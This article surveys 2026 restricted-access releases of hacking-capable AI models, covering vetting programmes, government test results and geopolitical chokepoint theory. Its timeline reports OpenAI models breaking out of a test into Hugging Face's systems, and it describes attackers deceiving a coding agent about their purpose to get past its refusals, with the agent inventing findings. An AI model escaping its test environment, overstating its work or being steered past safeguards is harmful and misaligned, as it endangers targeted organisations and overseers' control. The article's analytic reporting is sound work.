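# Restricted-access release of powerful AI models: government access, allied inclusion and rival reactions

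## Restricted release and the models that prompted it

Restricted release means making an artificial-intelligence model available only to organisations that its developer or a government has approved. The practice spread in 2026, when the newest large language models (the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) became good enough at breaking into computers that their makers hesitated to sell them to everyone. The main case is Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and said it would not make generally available. Through a programme called *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic let a dozen launch partners and more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software use the model for defensive work.

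In a general release, any customer in the countries the developer serves can use the model. The developer still runs it on machines it controls, so it can monitor use, block requests and close accounts. A staged release widens access step by step, with the aim of reaching general availability. In an open-weight release, the developer gives up control by publishing the model's parameters (its "weights", the numbers that training produced). Anyone can then download the weights, run the model privately and remove its restraints, and nobody can recall the model afterwards.

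GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows how these arrangements differ. On 14 August 2026, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments, which is a restricted release. Z.ai also said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, so the plan as a whole is a staged release. The plan goes further than general availability because releasing the weights would make GLM-5.3 an open-weight model. In a general release, Z.ai would have kept the weights and sold use of the model to all customers through its own service.

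### Finding a flaw and using it

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never meant to allow. In one common kind, the program sets aside memory for an input of a certain length but fails to check the length, so an overlong input spills into neighbouring memory. To find such a mistake, a researcher reads the code, guesses where it might fail and tests the guess with awkward inputs. A crash is good evidence that the guess was right. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of Project Glasswing from Queen Mary University of London, AI finds memory flaws more easily than any other class because a model can check its own guesses with almost no effort.

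Exploiting a flaw is usually harder than finding it. A crash only stops the program, so an attacker who wants more has to turn the crash into control. This typically happens in stages. The attacker reads and writes memory that should be out of reach, then redirects the program, and finally runs code of their choice, which security researchers call arbitrary code execution. Browsers and operating systems have several layers of protection designed to stop an attack partway through these stages.

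A researcher who reports a flaw to the vendor commonly allows a set period, often 90 days, to release a fix before the details become public. A flaw is a zero-day vulnerability if no fix exists when someone finds or first exploits it. Zero-days matter most because even users who install every update have no protection against them. Mosk cites research in which such flaws stayed open for a median of 9 days, and a mean of 34, after someone had detected an attack. Even after a fix is released, the flaw still works against everyone who has not installed the fix.

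Defender and attacker do the same work almost to the end. Both search the same code for the same mistakes, and the defender often wants a working exploit too, because it proves that the flaw is real and deserves attention ahead of everything else in the queue. They part ways only when one of them writes to the vendor and the other breaks in. Nor is the skill easy to separate from ordinary programming. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to hack, Mosk notes; the ability came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. It is hard to see how a developer could take it out and still have a good programmer left. (Developers can certainly put more in: Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise on cyber tasks.)

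This overlap limits what safeguards can do. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests, and they work best when a request states a harmful purpose. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.3's predecessor refused most of the openly malicious requests but none of the ten exploit-development tasks presented without malicious framing.

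If a request does not reveal its purpose, a developer can instead look at who is making it. Under vetted access, developers check a user's identity and purpose, and then often relax the safeguards. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did this in May 2026 with GPT-5.5 Cyber, which ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* describes as a limited preview for security professionals only. The same family of models can therefore be on general release with its safeguards in place and on restricted release with some of them relaxed.

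### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers had already lied about their purpose to get an AI model's help with spying. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used its coding agent, then open to ordinary customers, to spy on roughly thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic had detected the campaign that September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the operators convinced the model it was doing defensive security testing, then left it an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and stepped in at a few decision points.

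Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and the model overstated some findings and invented others, so people had to check its work. The analysts whom Woodward and Rogoyski cite thought the tools unsophisticated and saw the novelty in the orchestration and volume of the attacks. The attribution comes from Anthropic itself. The episode still counts against relying on refusals alone, since the attackers got past them by lying about their purpose. It also counts in favour of hosted models, since Anthropic could catch the group because it was using Anthropic's service. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer would have been watching.

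### What independent tests found for Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often examines models before their launch, tested Mythos Preview in April. The tests included capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a small target system and retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises, and no model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

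Such exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion requires many steps in sequence. AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier model from February, never finished in ten attempts and completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

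In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the first network in 6 of 10 attempts, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished it in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference could be due to chance. But the newer Mythos Preview also solved a second, industrial network in 3 of 10 attempts, which the April version had never done. Versions of a model with the same name can therefore differ in capability, and Anthropic improved this one while access to it was still restricted.

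Neither network had people watching for intruders, defensive tools, or a penalty for setting off an alarm, and the model started with access to each network. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, and said it could not tell how the model would perform against well-defended ones. Results were still improving at the spending limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes, and by which developers charge). From this, the writer Drew Breunig concluded that to secure a system, defenders must now spend more on finding exploits than attackers will (reported in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison, 2026).

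ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures skill at exploiting known flaws but not at discovering zero-days. For each of 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, the model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI ran its own version of the test and scored Mythos Preview at 57.2, GPT-5.5 at 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time, at 38.1, each give or take about one point.

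Those figures are percentages of intermediate goals, sixteen for each flaw, from triggering the crash up to arbitrary code execution. They do not mean that Mythos Preview broke the browser engine 57% of the time, and they understate its lead in arbitrary code execution. *ExploitBench* (2026) reports that a preview model unavailable to the public achieved this on 18 of the 41 flaws. The Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* identifies that model as Mythos Preview and reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded on only one flaw. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself for the original leaderboard, and the benchmark's authors then verified the results. CAISI's separate run also put Mythos Preview well ahead, which removes most of the concern about independence.

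On other tests, Mythos Preview's lead was smaller or absent. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on CAISI's set of difficult capture-the-flag problems, at 70.5% against 65.6%. Another academic benchmark, *ExploitGym* (2026), covers ordinary programs and the core of the Linux operating system as well as V8. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview turned 157 of its 898 real flaws into working exploits, and GPT-5.5 turned 120. The research group Epoch AI points out that scores on many of the tests first used to compare the two models were close to the maximum, which hid a large gap in exploit development. That seems right for exploits, but Mythos Preview was not far ahead at everything. On the 32-step network, its April version did no better than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released generally with safeguards.

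### Later models

AISI also estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI counts their jumps among the largest it has seen since it began testing, though in May it would not say whether they marked a new, faster trend. The trend was also becoming harder to measure. The set had only six of its longest tasks, a small sample for estimating a trend, and Mythos Preview completed all of them on every attempt.

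By late July several models had caught up with Mythos Preview on the 32-step network. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed well behind the best American models, which averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps and achieved arbitrary code execution on 20 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. By then, four closed models already released to the public had completed the network, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the network, ahead of Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview. The testers had switched off the filters that surround the American models in normal use, so ordinary customers did not have quite the same capabilities. Still, three and a half months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview unfit for general release, models with comparable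 underlying skill were publicly available behind safeguards.

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, it confirmed that the model met this threshold. Under OpenAI's definition, such a model can, given suitable tools and access, find previously unknown flaws and develop working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without step-by-step human direction. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which the security company Irregular produced in cooperation with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

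The strongest result so far dates from 1 December 2026, and it answers part of the complaint about undefended networks. AISI had spent five months on "Zero Energy", a simulated research company with hardened systems, automated protection on its machines and no attack path planted in advance. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours, perhaps for a single fast run; the median is the safer figure.)

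AISI listed many reservations about the result. It had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than it had intended. The target had no security team or AI system responding to alarms, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today. The target was therefore easier to attack than a well-run company, but AISI still called the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because larger budgets, better tooling or a human directing the models could all improve on it. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber-defence authority, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but he also called it a significant step up.

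### Main events, April to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to participants in Project Glasswing | Mosk |
| By 14 April | AISI publishes its first test results for Mythos Preview | Willison |
| May | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Cyber to security professionals only | ITPro |
| May | AISI reports that a newer Mythos Preview has completed both of its test networks | AISI |
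| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | Mosk |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department requires licences before any foreign person may use Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (the June directive); Anthropic disables both models for everyone | Woodward and Rogoyski |
| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model | CAISI |
| 16 July | The Chinese company Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3, with open weights to follow | UK AISI and CAISI |
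| July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke out of a test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face | Woodward and Rogoyski |
| 23 July | The British and American testing bodies publish their joint assessment of Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| 7 August | OpenAI says that it cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra | OpenAI |
| 14 August | Z.ai limits GLM-5.3 to selected partners and delays its weights by two weeks | Axios |
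| September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, which meets its Critical cyber threshold | OpenAI |
| November | Mosk publishes a study of how Project Glasswing affected defenders and attackers | Mosk |
| 1 December | AISI reports that two OpenAI models have solved its hardened test network | Help Net Security |

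## How the access programmes work, and how developers compete through them

By autumn 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each ran an access programme for its most cyber-capable models. Anthropic first picked partners itself and later switched to applications. OpenAI was taking applications from individuals by April, and Google recruits largely through its cloud business.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, although ITPro's *Anthropic is worried hackers could abuse its Claude Mythos AI model* reports that the company was also discussing the model with US officials. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists twelve launch partners, Anthropic itself and eleven others: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered the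 model to the other participants through their cloud services, while Google was building models to compete with it.

At first, participants mostly used Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), many were also using it to write patches and check new code before release. Anthropic's list of suitable tasks also includes penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission to see how far an intruder would get.

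The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits, enough to buy 800 billion output tokens at the list price. It also promised $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 already in the programme. Many came from industries barely represented in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers compromised it, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access to the model. In its announcement, Anthropic predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and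 maintainers would need such capabilities, which is probably too many for it to select individually.

### One model under two names

In that June post, Anthropic said it had not yet developed safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release at this level, and knew of no developer that had. It released Fable 5 to the public within ten days. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* explains that the two models share a base model. Fable 5 has conservative safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 goes to a small group of partners without those safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity.

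According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Fable 5 blocked dual-use cyber work, which helps both attackers and defenders. Anthropic had given up on separating legitimate from malicious use, so penetration testers lost the same functions as criminals.

Anthropic has updated both models twice since then and kept the split between them. With Fable 5.2, the version on sale in November, filters check each request, and a less capable model answers many of the flagged ones. In most Claude applications, flagged cyber questions go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Outside those fields, customers lose very little. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes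 the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards.

Both versions start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the barrier to using Mythos is the approval, not a premium. Approved customers pay about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April.

In August Anthropic opened another route, which lets customers benefit from Mythos 5 without giving it instructions. Its Claude Security product runs the model over a customer's code and returns a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix. A person must approve every patch. Anthropic reasons that most of the danger comes from users who can steer a model towards harmful ends, and that a user who receives only a patch or an alert has little chance to do so. This seems right for patches. A list of unfixed flaws is riskier because it is as useful to an attacker as to the code's owner, so much of the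 safety depends on whether the customer owns the code.

### The Cyber Verification Program

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. Until then, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the older scheme had only relaxed the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's less powerful models. The merged programme also covers Mythos and has three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives their current terms.

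Defense Access is for work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and confirming that a suspected flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a paid plan and a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The programme is much more open than Glasswing, since an independent researcher with an ordinary subscription can now get Mythos, though not for offensive work.

Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorised penetration testing. It is available only to organisations, for up to 75 users. They must attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic also asks for evidence that the team does this work for a living, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. Reviews are meant to take two weeks but currently take longer because of high demand.

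The top tier, Specialized Access, is for teams with permission to attack systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfer systems. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). A company does not qualify just by operating a power grid, because Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most grid operators. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, among other activities.

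Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten multistage attack exercises. With no approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50 (68%). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports about the same success rate, 67.6%, for Opus 5.5 with no safeguards.

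The test had only ten exercises and Anthropic ran it itself, but the difference between the tiers is too large to be chance. Under Defense Access, the filters still block most attacks. From Red Team Access upwards, they block little except extreme actions such as deploying ransomware, so preventing misuse depends on whom Anthropic admits and how closely it monitors them.

### Daybreak and the limits on Astra

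OpenAI offered access more widely from the start. According to TestingCatalog, in April it was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme from a small pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, with a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. The scheme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products, and since 10 August it has had two tiers, Blue and Red.

The two tiers relax different safeguards. At the August launch, Daybreak Blue removed the filters around the model for approved defenders but did not change the model's trained refusals. Daybreak Red gave access to models that OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and 2.0% with Blue. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, under Red, completed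 95.0%.

OpenAI wrote that test and filled it with the riskiest kinds of request, so Blue may still be useful for ordinary defence. But a defender who needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real gets almost no help from Blue, and individuals cannot apply for Red.

OpenAI tightened the arrangement with GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it released the model on 3 September, two days after rating it "Critical" for cybersecurity, first to organisations in Daybreak and then, within days, to paying customers generally. OpenAI withheld particular functions instead of the whole model. At launch, ordinary users could have Astra review code for security but not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

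OpenAI keeps Astra's standard safeguards in place for users with Blue approval, unless their organisation also has Red approval. It dropped that exception for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November and also rated Critical.

With OpenAI's latest models, this approach has given ordinary customers less help with security even as the underlying models got better at hacking. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an internal OpenAI test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra achieved arbitrary code execution in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet OpenAI concedes that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cyber work, and that the stricter defaults hinder some legitimate research.

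OpenAI announced its strongest hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, as a separate product on 5 November. It offers the model only to Red organisations that pass a further approval and connect from network addresses registered in advance. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model beats GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse.

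### Google's Fairwind and Gemini 4 Argon

Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September with more than 650 partners. It put governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used technology first, according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026). They received Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a relatively cheap model, and CodeMender, a tool that uses the model to find flaws and write fixes. Google checks an organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct before admitting it, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams.

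Four weeks later Google used Fairwind for its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. At first it limited the whole model, not just its cyber functions, to vetted partners and its own staff. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that Google wanted early testers' feedback to strengthen Argon's safeguards before it expanded access. Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan and paying developers were to get access next, but Google gave no date. Argon's staged release makes general customers wait for the model, while OpenAI's customers got Astra within days but may never get all of it.

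| | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI: Daybreak | Google: Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vets | Anthropic; jointly with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI, with a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Google, through background checks on organisations |
| What approval unlocks | Mythos, and fewer blocks on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, depending on the tier | Blue: fewer refusals on some general models. Red: fewer refusals on the newest models as well, plus specialised cyber models | Gemini models for cyber defence, CodeMender and, from 30 September, early access to Argon |
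| Monitoring | Anthropic keeps customers' data to look for misuse, with exemptions for some organisations | OpenAI monitors use; approval does not exempt a customer from data retention | Partners must track their employees' use; Google monitors Argon's reasoning and actions |
| How access ends | Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies; exceeding the user limit suspends access | Daybreak's help pages give no general rule; individuals without a hardware security key by 1 October lost eligibility | Fairwind's programme page gives no rule |
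| Source | Anthropic | OpenAI; OpenAI; OpenAI | Google DeepMind; Flynn; BOL News |

The last row matters to a hospital or bank that builds its defences around one of these models. Only Anthropic states plainly that it can withdraw access, a decision it reserves to its "sole discretion". OpenAI does warn customers that buying its services does not guarantee them a place in Daybreak.

### Partners and the firms left outside

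Developers still compete on price despite the restrictions. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 both came out in November at $8 and $40 per million tokens, each 20% cheaper than the model it replaced.

Large firms benefited from Glasswing at first. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, had Mythos Preview from the first day. Rivals that Anthropic had not picked could apply for relaxed safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, but they had no comparable way to apply for Mythos until October. In August Anthropic also began working with its partners to build Mythos 5 into their products, which promised them products that excluded rivals could not match. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) is a news item about a single security company's acceptance into the older verification scheme, which suggests that even this was worth publicising.

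Anthropic's published reasons are a fair answer to part of this. It chose organisations by how much damage an attack on their code could do, and code that 100 million people depend on tends to belong to large organisations. Any programme that used this criterion would appear to favour incumbents, whatever the developer's motives. Anthropic also argues that the quickest way to reach hospitals and utilities is through the security tools they already use. To support the other end of the market, it announced $35 million in credits in August for organisations that help secure open-source software.

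The current terms are easier for small firms to meet. A testing company without any of the usual accreditations can still qualify for Red Team Access if it has existed for a year, employs two certified testers and can provide evidence of recent work. I don't think these terms reserve access for established companies, but they do exclude firms less than a year old unless they have another recognised credential.

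Developers' control over products built on their models looks like the more lasting problem. A security firm that wants to use Claude's advanced cyber capabilities for customers needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic accepts services in which the firm's own staff operate the model, and defensive products in which customers cannot direct it. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI does not allow Daybreak access in customer-facing products. It runs a separate partner programme and contacts applicants whose work it considers "a good fit". Google forbids its partners to share or resell access.

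These rules all have good safety reasons, since a reseller could quickly undo the vetting. But Anthropic sells Claude Security, OpenAI sells Daybreak and Google sells CodeMender, so each developer is deciding which of its potential competitors may use its best model. The terms give the developers and their partners a chance to take business from excluded firms, but they are not evidence that any firm has lost customers as a result.

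### Scarce computing power

A developer without enough chips to serve everyone might find it convenient to present restricted access as a safety measure. The early facts about Mythos Preview are consistent with this suspicion. The price was high, about 50 organisations had access, and access widened as the price fell.

A shortage of computing power does not easily explain the restriction on Mythos 5. From June, Anthropic offered the general public the same base model, under the name Fable 5, while it kept Mythos 5 restricted, and there is no obvious reason why the restricted version should need more computing power per request. Anthropic does ration use, but through prices and caps that apply to both. Subscribers on its Max and Ultra plans can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable combined, and Pro subscribers must buy credits to use Mythos. A shortage could still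 have contributed between April and June, when nobody outside Glasswing could buy the model under either name. The $100 million in credits is weak evidence against this, because a company desperate for capacity would not normally give it away.

Scarcity explains even less of OpenAI's policy. OpenAI lets paying customers use Astra for long programming jobs but refuses to give them exploits, even though producing exploits requires no special machines. There is less evidence about Google. Thousands of its employees were already using Argon when it was announced, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*, and Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* gives an introductory price of $2 and $10 per million tokens. It would be strange for a company trying to hold down demand to charge so little, though a phased launch would also give Google time to add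 capacity.

### Restriction as advertising

Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is good publicity for its developer. ITPro said in April that it was unusual for a technology company to announce a gated release, and noted that Anthropic was approaching a possible stock-market flotation later in the year. Developers have used their restricted models to promote themselves. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, it announced that the model had found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Google said that Argon had found a critical flaw in hospital software that earlier frontier models had missed.

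Some of the developers' promotional claims are weak evidence. Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 lists its score of 76.3% on a cyber test beside 61% for GPT-6 Cyber. According to a note underneath, each developer's score comes from different tasks, so a buyer can learn almost nothing from the comparison. Compliance with dangerous requests has also become a selling point among approved customers. OpenAI promoted GPT-5.6-Cyber by reporting that it would carry out 95.0% of high-risk requests, up from 57.3% for the previous cyber model.

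The developers give defensive reasons for restricting access. In April Anthropic said that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and that defenders had to act first. Tulsee Doshi, who leads Google's Gemini product work, told CNBC that the phased launch gave Google more confidence and put Argon in defenders' hands "as soon as possible". A developer seeking publicity could give the same reasons, so these statements don't establish the companies' motives. Independent tests of Mythos Preview are more informative, since they confirmed that the model Anthropic was restricting was unusually capable.

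OpenAI's conduct in November is also hard to explain as marketing, because the company made its new flagship worse at permitted security work and admitted it. Customers were already complaining. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August many defenders were meeting high refusal rates from the leading models. In November The Vanguard USA cited a TechCrunch report that some security researchers felt Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Those researchers can download the same open-weight models, so a developer that restricts too tightly risks losing the defenders it meant to help.

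## What makes a restricted release a strategic act

A strategic act is a choice that a company or state makes to influence what other states and companies do, or that others believe it made for that reason. The definition includes belief because outsiders can rarely prove why a developer restricted a model, but foreign governments have to respond anyway. A developer might restrict a model only because it worries about criminals, and a foreign government might still treat the decision as a hostile move.

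Intent is what the developer wanted. Effect is what the choice changed for other people, whether or not the developer intended it, and perception is what those people think the developer wanted. Anthropic said that Project Glasswing was for defensive work. Mosk finds that it also left firms in some countries with less secure software than firms in others, and compares it to an export control. Although a private company made the choice, access to a strategic technology followed geopolitical lines. Glasswing was therefore strategic in effect, even if nobody at Anthropic meant it to be, and a Chinese official who sees that effect has reason to suspect that it was intended.

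### Control at a distance

Most of the ideas needed to understand restricted releases are older than Mythos. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described a way of letting people use a model without giving them enough information to copy or alter it. The developer hosts the model, sets rules about who may use it and for what, and stops users from getting round those rules by modifying or rebuilding the model.

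Shevlane argues that publishing only part of a program gives users either too little information to run it or enough to do anything with it. Researchers at Microsoft published a chatbot that often produced offensive text, but left out the last piece of code it needed to generate text. Users couldn't generate text with it unless they found a substitute online, and those who did had a complete program. A developer that hosts the whole model can let people use it and still cut off their access later.

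Restricted release gets much of its strategic weight from the power to cut users off. That power lasts as long as the user needs the model, and a government that can give the developer orders can use it too. Shevlane considered the complaint that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that open release gives each user a freedom but no say over what anyone else does with the technology. That answer is reasonable within one country but offers little to a foreign state, whose citizens have no vote where the rules are made. Shevlane also raised the idea of screening out states early on, suggesting that developers could refuse governments that wanted AI for political repression.

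*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, focuses more on who should benefit. It defines differential access as strategically shaping access to models with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage. Under its scheme, developers rate a model's cyber skill in each area from 0 (none) to 6 (that of a well-resourced state), and the highest rating determines how tightly they restrict access. They promote low-risk models widely, manage access to riskier ones in tiers, and by default deny the riskiest to everyone except a few chosen defenders. At the extreme, only the developer and governments have the model.

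Those given access are mostly "keystone defenders", such as makers of operating systems and security products, whose fixes protect everyone who uses their software. More defenders can join as vendors repair existing flaws. The report also warns of an "offensive overhang", in which too few defenders have a capability and a state that builds it, or a thief who steals it, finds everyone else unprepared. It names Chinese intelligence services among those who might develop such capabilities, so even this defensive scheme works partly against a rival state.

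### Chokepoints and races

Ordinary commerce can give a state this kind of power without anyone planning it. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) observes that international networks for money and data tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers join those that already have the most users. A state with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's position in a network.

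One of Farrell and Newman's two main cases is SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange international payments. Banks set it up in the 1970s to replace telegrams and telex, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions. The United States and its allies could later use it to watch payments and cut countries off, though nobody had designed it as a weapon. A state with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies suited to using it. Farrell and Newman argue that the US could make its internet companies hand over information but had no domestic institutions for shutting other states out of the internet.

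Hosted AI models fit much of this account. The US has authority over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the June directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed that it could use export-control law to close the chokepoint. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, without regard to alliances. Hosted models could also create a panopticon effect. A foreign company that uses one to search its code for flaws sends the code abroad and gets back a list of unfixed flaws, both of which would interest an intelligence agency.

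The comparison is weaker on network effects. SWIFT becomes more useful to each bank as others join, so leaving is hard. A bank that uses Mythos gains little from other banks using it, and can switch when a comparable model appears. Farrell and Newman exempt goods that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure from their argument. A frontier model is therefore a chokepoint only while the alternatives are clearly worse. For Mythos Preview, that lasted only months on some tests.

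Chokepoints also lead people to build alternatives. Germany responded to British control of undersea telegraph cables by trying to develop wireless, and banks built SWIFT itself partly because they feared depending on a system owned by a New York competitor.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is mainly about AI far stronger than today's. It argues that a state with vastly better AI than its rivals could dominate them, or endanger them by losing control of that AI. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project rather than let it finish, which is feasible because data centres are hard to protect from spies, hackers and missiles. Since every government can work this out, none should expect a bid for supremacy to succeed. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

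Their list of possible "superweapons" includes an AI cyberweapon that could suddenly and comprehensively destroy a country's critical infrastructure. They class it as "subnuclear" because it would give a state great advantages without neutralizing its enemies' nuclear deterrent. Nothing in AISI's April tests suggested that Mythos Preview was close to having this capability.

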